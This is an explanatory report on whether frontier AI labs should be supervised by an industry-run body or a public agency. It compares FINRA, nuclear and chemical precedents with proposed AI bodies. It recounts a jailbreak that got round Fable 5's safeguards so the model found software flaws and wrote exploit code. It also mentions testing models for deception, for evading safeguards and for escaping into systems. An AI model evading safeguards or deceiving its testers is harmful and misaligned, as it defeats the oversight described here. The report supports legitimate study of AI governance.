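# Who should supervise frontier AI developers: an industry-run body or a standing public technical agency

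## What supervising an AI developer involves

A frontier AI developer, or "lab" for short, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A supervisor oversees a lab continuously. It sets rules for the lab, sees and judges what the lab does, and can act on that judgement. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had such supervisors for decades. Frontier labs in the United States have so far been only partly supervised, and the debate in 2026 is over whether the rest should be done by a body that the industry funds and governs or by a permanent public agency with its own technical staff.

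Few firms develop frontier AI. In Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the "four leading AI labs" are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta usually belongs on the list too. Its chief executive signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September alongside the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). TechCentral, a South African technology news site, judged that DeepSeek and Zhipu in China were closing in on the frontier by July.

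A law needs a more precise criterion than a list of names, and legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. A US reporting rule, since revoked, started at 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that such thresholds now miss a lot, because developers can also increase a model's capability after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. By his figures, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. Australia's government, which announced plans for a frontier AI regulator in November, has left thresholds for later. For now it describes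 frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", as quoted in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

### Six tasks

Supervision breaks down into six tasks, and nothing forces one body to do them all.

Someone has to write testable standards for what a lab must do and how much danger in a model is too much. AI has few such standards. For example, Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry has no agreed way to grade the severity of jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, so developers cannot tell which to fix first and governments cannot tell when to step in. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds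 of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it.

A supervisor also needs information, most of which the developer holds. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer (Ziosi 2026), describes the bargain behind that law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to check.

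Outside experts check a developer by testing its model for dangerous abilities, ideally before release, or by inspecting how the firm runs and guards the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both do such testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all given CAISI models to test, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that as models grow more powerful, it becomes harder to understand why they do what they do. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use and found the basic technology for fifteen of them already in commercial service, but he judged it ready only where the company running the model cooperates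 and the user has modest skills.

Someone has to decide what follows from test results, such as whether a model that is good at finding software flaws may go on sale and on what conditions, and then answer for that decision. The decision also has to be enforced, which might mean a fine, an order to withdraw the model or, in an industry body, expulsion.

Last, a supervisor learns from incidents and uses the lessons to update the standards. In a recent Australian case, officials carried out a cross-agency review after an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics site. They made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of such events.

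### Who could do them

At one end of the range, each company answers for itself. Meta wants neither a private nor a public body to supervise the labs, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg's reason, according to Fladgate, is that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The September accord goes slightly further, because the companies that signed it voluntarily accepted that internal and external auditors should assess safety. President Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". A White House task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), though no federal statute requires them to meet that deadline.

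In a voluntary industry body, rival labs agree on common standards and any of them can leave. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which in July included every major lab except xAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they intend to launch without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

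Industry supervision changes considerably when a public authority can approve, overrule or replace the industry body's decisions. Almost everyone who proposes this arrangement for AI points to finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, polices US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) stresses how much FINRA relies on law. FINRA enforces statutes passed by Congress as well as rules written by the industry, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, and this point helps their case, but anyone who wants a "FINRA for AI" still has to say which statutes it would enforce and which public body would supervise it.

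A public agency can also hold the power and leave inspections to private auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California will soon start designating and overseeing private organisations that verify AI risks. Two bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would do something similar nationally. Independent organisations would do the testing, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model.

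The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in having the agency do the work itself. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. None of these bills is law, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Real schemes rarely fall at a single point on this range. SB 53 starts with a company's own policy, requires the company to publish it, and then lets the state check it. Because you can learn very little from a body's name, it helps to ask who does each of the six tasks under any proposal.

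### Voluntary review by government

In 2026 the federal government chose an arrangement outside the range. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. The National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks, and the government would manage a window for reviewing models before release. Companies decide whether to take part, and Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that in the same order the president disclaimed any authority to create licences, preclearance or permits for AI models.

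Such a review is neither regulation nor self-regulation. A firm that stays away breaks no rule, and a firm that takes part gains little it can rely on, because the order contains no safe harbour, meaning no promise that the government will leave alone a company that has done what officials asked. Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules for its members and enforces them, and here the industry does neither. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review from accountability by purpose. Review lets the two sides exchange information and spot risks, while accountability also requires standards, independent evaluation and some way to compare a firm's conduct with its commitments. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for other industries and would presumably like to see one here, but the distinction is still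 sound, and events tested it within ten days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. It had also told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to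 a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail.

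The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which were built for physical goods, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

It is still disputed whether the danger justified this. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic is not neutral, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the company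 had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the situation by fixing the problem or pausing access. The government pulled the model because its safeguards had failed, yet according to Anthropic, the government's own researchers at CAISI tested those safeguards and their replacements and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The dispute ended in a negotiation. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work beside its evaluators and computing power for its tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department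 had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). "Approve" is a term used in licensing, which the president had disclaimed four weeks earlier. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners.

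Different organizations did most of the supervisory tasks during those weeks. A company that was both an investor and a business partner supplied the information, Anthropic and CAISI ran tests after the fact, and the Commerce Department made the decision and enforced it. But there was no standard that anyone could have read beforehand, and no body whose job was to weigh the evidence before the government acted. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than rules made by statute or through ordinary agency procedure.

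The labs responded by asking for a supervisor they could predict. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". If one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, it argued, no lab could safely launch anything. OpenAI said that the kind of process behind the limits on GPT-5.6 should not become the long-term default. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a federal agency with power to block models only days before the shutdown. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within about a day. By 15 September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times'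 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Predictability helps companies commercially, but a supervisor could provide it without making anyone safer. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in TechCentral's report that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems". It might not solve even those, because a standards body would leave the government's export-control powers as they were in June.

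The choice of supervisor therefore depends on three questions. Can a body that the developers pay for and run do the job, including the parts that cost its members money? What would a permanent public agency, funded by compulsory fees from the same developers, add? How far do lessons from other industries apply when the supervised firms are a few rivals that sell worldwide?

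## How an industry-run supervisor would work

FINRA, the usual model for an industry-run AI supervisor, is much less of a private club than the phrase "self-regulatory" suggests.

### The FINRA template

A US firm that wants to trade securities for the public must register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join FINRA. Federal law requires brokers to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. Until Congress ended the option in 1983, a broker could have the SEC supervise it directly instead of joining an association. FINRA's other powers depend on mandatory membership, because a firm that is expelled or resigns in protest at a new rule has to stop dealing with the public.

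Member firms fund FINRA, but public governors outnumber industry governors on its board 12 to 10, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the deadline, to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings. A contested rule can take up to 240 days. FINRA can put some minor changes into force on the day it files them, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

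Suppose FINRA's examiners suspect a brokerage firm of overcharging customers. Enforcement staff can demand documents and testimony, and a firm can lose its membership just for refusing. Most cases settle. If the firm contests the charge, a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people with industry experience hear the case as a panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

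Some legal scholars think FINRA's oversight of brokers stopped being self-regulation a while ago, because the SEC has gradually taken over the decisions and left FINRA with the work, a shift often called federalization. Congress let brokers form a registered association in 1938. In 1975 it made nearly every rule change subject to the SEC's advance approval and let the SEC rewrite rules, and in 1983 it made membership compulsory. William Birdthistle and Todd Henderson argued in *Becoming a Fifth Branch* (2013) that financial self-regulators were turning into quasi-governmental bodies.

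The formal powers support that view, but practice is harder to interpret. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely edits a self-regulator's rules. This may be because the SEC is content to leave most choices to FINRA, or because FINRA's staff propose only what they expect the SEC to accept. The record of approvals would look much the same either way. But if the federalization argument is even roughly right, finance has a public regulator with a privately paid workforce, and copying FINRA without the SEC would reproduce only the workforce.

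### Four designs for AI

Four versions of an industry-run AI supervisor appeared between June and September 2026. Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), Hassabis published his own framework, the Treasury helped draft a plan, and three labs began to set up SAFA.

| | FARO | Hassabis's framework | Treasury draft | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of frontier models | Labs whose models pass set benchmarks | Not public | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others undecided |
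| Board | Independent and industry directors, ratio open | Reportedly a majority of independents | Not public | Not settled |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided | Not announced |
| Tests | Yearly audits of procedure, later of models | Review up to 30 days before release | Undecided | Standards for outside testers; own testing undecided |
| Sanctions | None specified | In a later phase, no US release without a pass | Not public | None specified |
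| Public backstop | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Federal oversight, agency open | SEC | None |

The row on sanctions has the least detail. Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before the labs did, also considers enforcement the least developed part of these plans.

### Google's FARO

Google proposed the FARO in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google would use the 10^26 threshold only until there is a better test, based on how much a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, could write that test. If the FARO wrote it, established labs could draw the boundary to suit themselves, so Thomas would give the job to the public supervisor.

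At first, each lab would publish its own safety framework, setting out its risk thresholds, its countermeasures, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what it will do after an incident. Once a year, a professional audit firm would check whether the lab had followed this framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the lab would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied suitable testing standards. Auditors would examine the models themselves only after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

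A FARO could run for some time without anyone testing a model on its behalf. The early audits would check whether a lab had kept its own promises, so a lab that had promised little would pass. Google would also limit what auditors see and who reads their reports. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, which are developers' summaries of their own models. A company could respond to the findings and plan its corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google has good reasons for these limits, since it wants to protect trade secrets and keep security flaws from attackers, but outsiders would be unable to tell which labs had clean audits and which had bad ones.

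It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's head of global affairs, Walker (2026), describes the audits as "voluntary", but the white paper compares the FARO to private bodies that write and enforce binding rules, subject to a government agency's veto. Among its examples, FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the power grid, fit that description. The American Medical Association does not, since doctors don't have to join it.

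### A model's path through the Hassabis procedure

Hassabis was running Google DeepMind when he published his framework on 14 July. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His proposal is more ambitious than his employer's because his standards body would assess models from the start.

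Under the procedure Hassabis sets out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a lab that plans to release a new model first has to find out whether the model counts as "Frontier-class". It does if it scores above thresholds on benchmarks that the standards body chooses and regularly updates. Models below the thresholds, for instance from a start-up or a university, are exempt.

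In the first, voluntary phase, the lab would hand over its model sometime in September. Hassabis writes of review "up to 30 days before release", which reads as a maximum, so a lab that gave the testers one week would still be taking part. The testers would measure how much the model could help with cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security matters. They could also look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards when the model acts on its own. Hassabis would also have them check for good practice, such as whether the model reasons in text that a person can read.

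The lab might know these tests well, because the standards body would at first write them in consultation with the labs. A developer can tune a model to a familiar test without making it any safer, so a good score on one is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. To address this, Hassabis wants the body to eventually build tests that it keeps secret from the labs.

In the voluntary phase, the test results would have no legal force, and the lab could release its model on 1 October even if they were alarming. In the later phase, the model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly once the procedure proves "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that it had. He also does not say who would sign a verdict, how soon a lab could resubmit a model that failed, or where it could appeal.

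Thomas fills in many of these steps. In his version, the enforcement staff are separate from the people who design the tests, and they audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If a developer disputes a finding, the two sides first try to agree on a remedy. If they can't, the body decides the case, and the developer can appeal to its board, then to the public supervisor and then to a federal court. The body would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor. This is close to FINRA's system, but a broker can wait out a two-year appeal more easily than an AI developer can. Labs replace their best models within months, so a ruling on appeal may often come too late to matter for the model in dispute.

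Thomas would also test models that a developer uses only inside the company. Hassabis would require a pass only for entry to the US market, so a lab could use a very capable model for its own research for months before anyone outside the lab saw it.

The review before release probably would not have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown, since outside testers had already attacked that model's safeguards at length. Hassabis also briefly proposes that labs work with the body on critical flaws found after release, which would be more useful in such a case. TechCentral described this as a managed patching process in place of a Friday-night directive.

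Hassabis's most far-reaching proposal, which he gives only half a sentence, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the danger were serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opens with this proposal. Antitrust law complicates any such agreement between rivals. This power would also make it very important who sits on the board. TechCentral reported that independent experts would form the majority, but Hassabis himself promises only a board that "includes" independent experts and open-source representatives.

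Thomas's proposal is more specific. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and the member firms would elect the industry governors jointly, so no company would have a seat of its own. Each new independent governor would need the approval of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. This rule would probably produce governors the industry respects, as Thomas wants, but it would also let the labs block any independent candidate they feared.

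### The Treasury draft

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported a government version, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it, according to the Bloomberg report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

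The plan's backers hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which feared cyberattacks that use AI, and the labs, which wanted an end to improvised interventions like those of June. Both industries would help set the standards, which is the one feature of the Treasury draft that the other designs lack. Banks have a reason to ask for strict tests because they are likely targets of a dangerous model. Officials had not settled which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

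The SEC is an odd choice in some ways. It mostly deals with companies that sell securities to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held in July. Thomas grants that no agency has more experience overseeing self-regulators, but he points out that the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological abilities. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI instead. CAISI's pre-release model testing would move into a new agency within the Commerce Department, and its standards work would stay with NIST.

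### How SAFA lost its public backstop

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for labs to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They wanted the federal government to oversee it. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator, which may have grown out of the Treasury plan, but the order stalled.

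Accounts of why the order stalled differ slightly, although both trace back to anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order won too little support inside the administration. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that it stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Both accounts could easily be true. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November midterm elections, so the labs went on alone.

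Under the September plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, which could be valuable because vague promises are hard to audit. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its testing capacity, but nobody had worked out how the two bodies would divide the testing.

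No law would make a lab join SAFA or stop it from leaving, so SAFA would lack the compulsory membership on which FINRA's other powers depend. The organisers did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most open-source developers, but they envisaged applying SAFA's standards to such developers later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how SAFA could do that without the developers' consent, since Meta could refuse to hand over a model.

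The working group seems to have wanted leaders who would bring some public authority. The people it discussed for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Its candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. Respected leaders would give SAFA some influence by making its criticism of a lab more embarrassing, but they could not compel a lab to act. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' older safety group, was sceptical of the plan and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public worry about a risk.

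SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. That is still within the labs' own timetable, which runs into early 2027.

A backstop could return, at least in part, without Congress. Thomas suggests the president use the Defense Production Act, a law that allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with protection from antitrust suits. The labs would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that complied. A lab could refuse to join, but it would lose government contracts. Binding rules and compulsory membership would need a statute.

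### Self-policing under the White House accord

Five days after the SAFA plan became public, six companies signed the president's voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interpreted the accord as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Unlike the four designs above, the accord creates no shared body, so each company polices itself.

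On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls, partly to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

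Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. A committee of the company's board reviews compliance, and if an auditor finds a serious problem and the committee decides to do nothing, the accord gives no outsider the power to overrule it. The White House has announced deadlines but no common standard for the auditors to apply, so two labs could meet every deadline with very different controls. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed after opposing a new regulator, which suggests that they did not think they were giving up much.

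The auditors may matter more than the accord. If several labs have external auditors working in January, SAFA would have people to accredit and a reason to write the standards those auditors now lack.

### The case for an industry body

Supporters of the FINRA model argue first that an industry body could attract the necessary experts. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and the labs pay them highly. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as his benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer's pay. An industry body could pay that, and Google adds that the body's staff could hold the security clearances needed for classified work. Member companies could also lend engineers to the committees that draft rules. Thomas would have each lab name safety officers, who could be licensed by the body and take concerns directly to its board. A safety officer who fell out with an employer would still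 have independent professional standing.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in principle give a public agency the same advantages, including high salaries, fees from industry and a faster way to make rules. But he argues that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator, though it has repeatedly done so for self-regulatory bodies in finance, energy and elsewhere. This is a claim about what American politicians will vote for, and the record supports him on that point.

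The argument that an industry-run body can act quickly is strong for a body like SAFA, which needs no legislation, but weaker for one that copies FINRA and needs a regulator's approval for its rules. Hassabis would like to update the tests perhaps every quarter. The SEC can take eight months to decide on a contested rule, and by then the body would want to replace the test it had submitted. The designers would probably have to exempt test updates from advance approval, much as FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect immediately. The supervisor would then rule on procedure, while the industry body chose the tests that determine which models pass.

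Supporters can also point out that the labs agree now and may not agree later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a US-led body that could limit access to models that were too dangerous. A voluntary body could act on this agreement while Congress is still holding hearings. But the agreement would equally support a public agency, which Amodei preferred.

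Thomas argues that an industry-run body could be more independent of the president than a federal agency. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so every federal supervisor now answers to the White House. A new president could not replace an entire private board on taking office if its members served staggered terms of more than four years and only the board could remove them. After the events of June, a lab might value that protection a great deal. The protection is incomplete, though, because in Thomas's design the federal supervisor approves the body's rules and budget and can veto new board members. He would, however, limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules and let the courts settle disputes.

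All of this assumes that the body would act against its own members. Thomas expects it to, partly because labs want to see their rivals scrutinised and any given rule will burden some labs more than others. This seems plausible for a rule that hurts one company, but less so for one that would delay every member's next release. Under his proposal, a statute would also oblige the body to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for failing to, or take over the case. SAFA, as the three labs planned it in September, would have no such statute or supervisor and would depend on rivalry alone.

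## When firms obey a body they run themselves: evidence from other industries

Nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and auditors in the United States have each set up a body to police their own members. Regulators and utilities credit the nuclear body with much of the improvement in reactor safety since 1979. Members of the chemical scheme cut their pollution no faster than firms outside it, and Congress replaced the auditors' scheme after it missed the fraud at Enron. The three bodies differed most in what a member stood to lose by ignoring them.

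### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most of the damage stayed inside the plant, but utilities realised that another accident could close every reactor in the country, because the country could get electricity from coal, gas and dams instead. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," one chief executive told his peers. Joseph Rees, who wrote the first in-depth account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered the institute a surprising success.

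INPO's inspectors include its own staff and engineers on loan from other utilities. They assess the state of a plant's equipment, its procedures and management, and how well its workers know their jobs. By 2010 they had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, or over 16 per plant (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). INPO briefs the utility's chief executive on the findings in person, in front of the company's managers.

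Once a year the utilities' chief executives meet in private, and INPO's president shows slides that name each utility and its grade, from one (the best) to five. Utilities graded one get a plaque, while those graded four or five have to sit through a frank discussion of their problems. One executive called this "management by embarrassment", and another told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's chief executive phones, "you call him back immediately".

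INPO took years to acquire this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and it gained more power to hold plants to account only after a review by senior executives, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO also had to give up some openness. At first it sent its inspection reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers, but Rees noticed that the reports were oddly tactful, because chief executives were nervous about the risks of blunt written criticism. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive told a federal inquiry that discussions had become more candid as a result.

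INPO's founders wanted directors from outside the industry but feared that plant owners would not accept such a board as legitimate, so utility executives took all the seats. INPO became strict anyway, which suggests that an independent majority on the board may matter less than the AI proposals assume.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO deals with a stubborn member. In the 1980s inspectors found that the plant's managers were not enforcing standards and that head office was not backing the necessary changes. A year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president sent a stern letter to the chief executive of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met him privately, but the next inspection still went badly. INPO then convened a panel from the industry, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors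 carried out the reforms. INPO also had help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO's grades also affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, utilities share the liability for a serious accident at any one plant, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, thinks that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership close to compulsory even though the law doesn't require it.

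American reactors have run much better since INPO began. Taylor and Wolak report that the reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because in the same period the NRC changed its own oversight, utilities merged, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Embarrassment could explain the improvement at the worst plants, but those plants also had the most room to improve.

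Every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April. Some of the others think it is too early to commit to a system that developed around large conventional reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC is cutting back its own oversight at the White House's direction, and Nieh defends plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Using INPO's success as a reason to weaken the NRC seems risky, because that success may depend partly on having the NRC behind it.

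### Chemicals

The chemical industry set up a much weaker body after a far deadlier accident. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who did not live near a plant mostly did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

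Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices, but each firm chose its own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. Firms graded their own progress every year, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but never did so for breaking the code.

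King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996 to find out whether membership made a difference. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants. Plants must report their toxic emissions to the federal government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's weighted total with the total expected for a plant of its size and industry.

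Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable firms, and their relative performance improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This is partly because the method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. But King and Lenox found no sign that it helped them, at a time when the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half.

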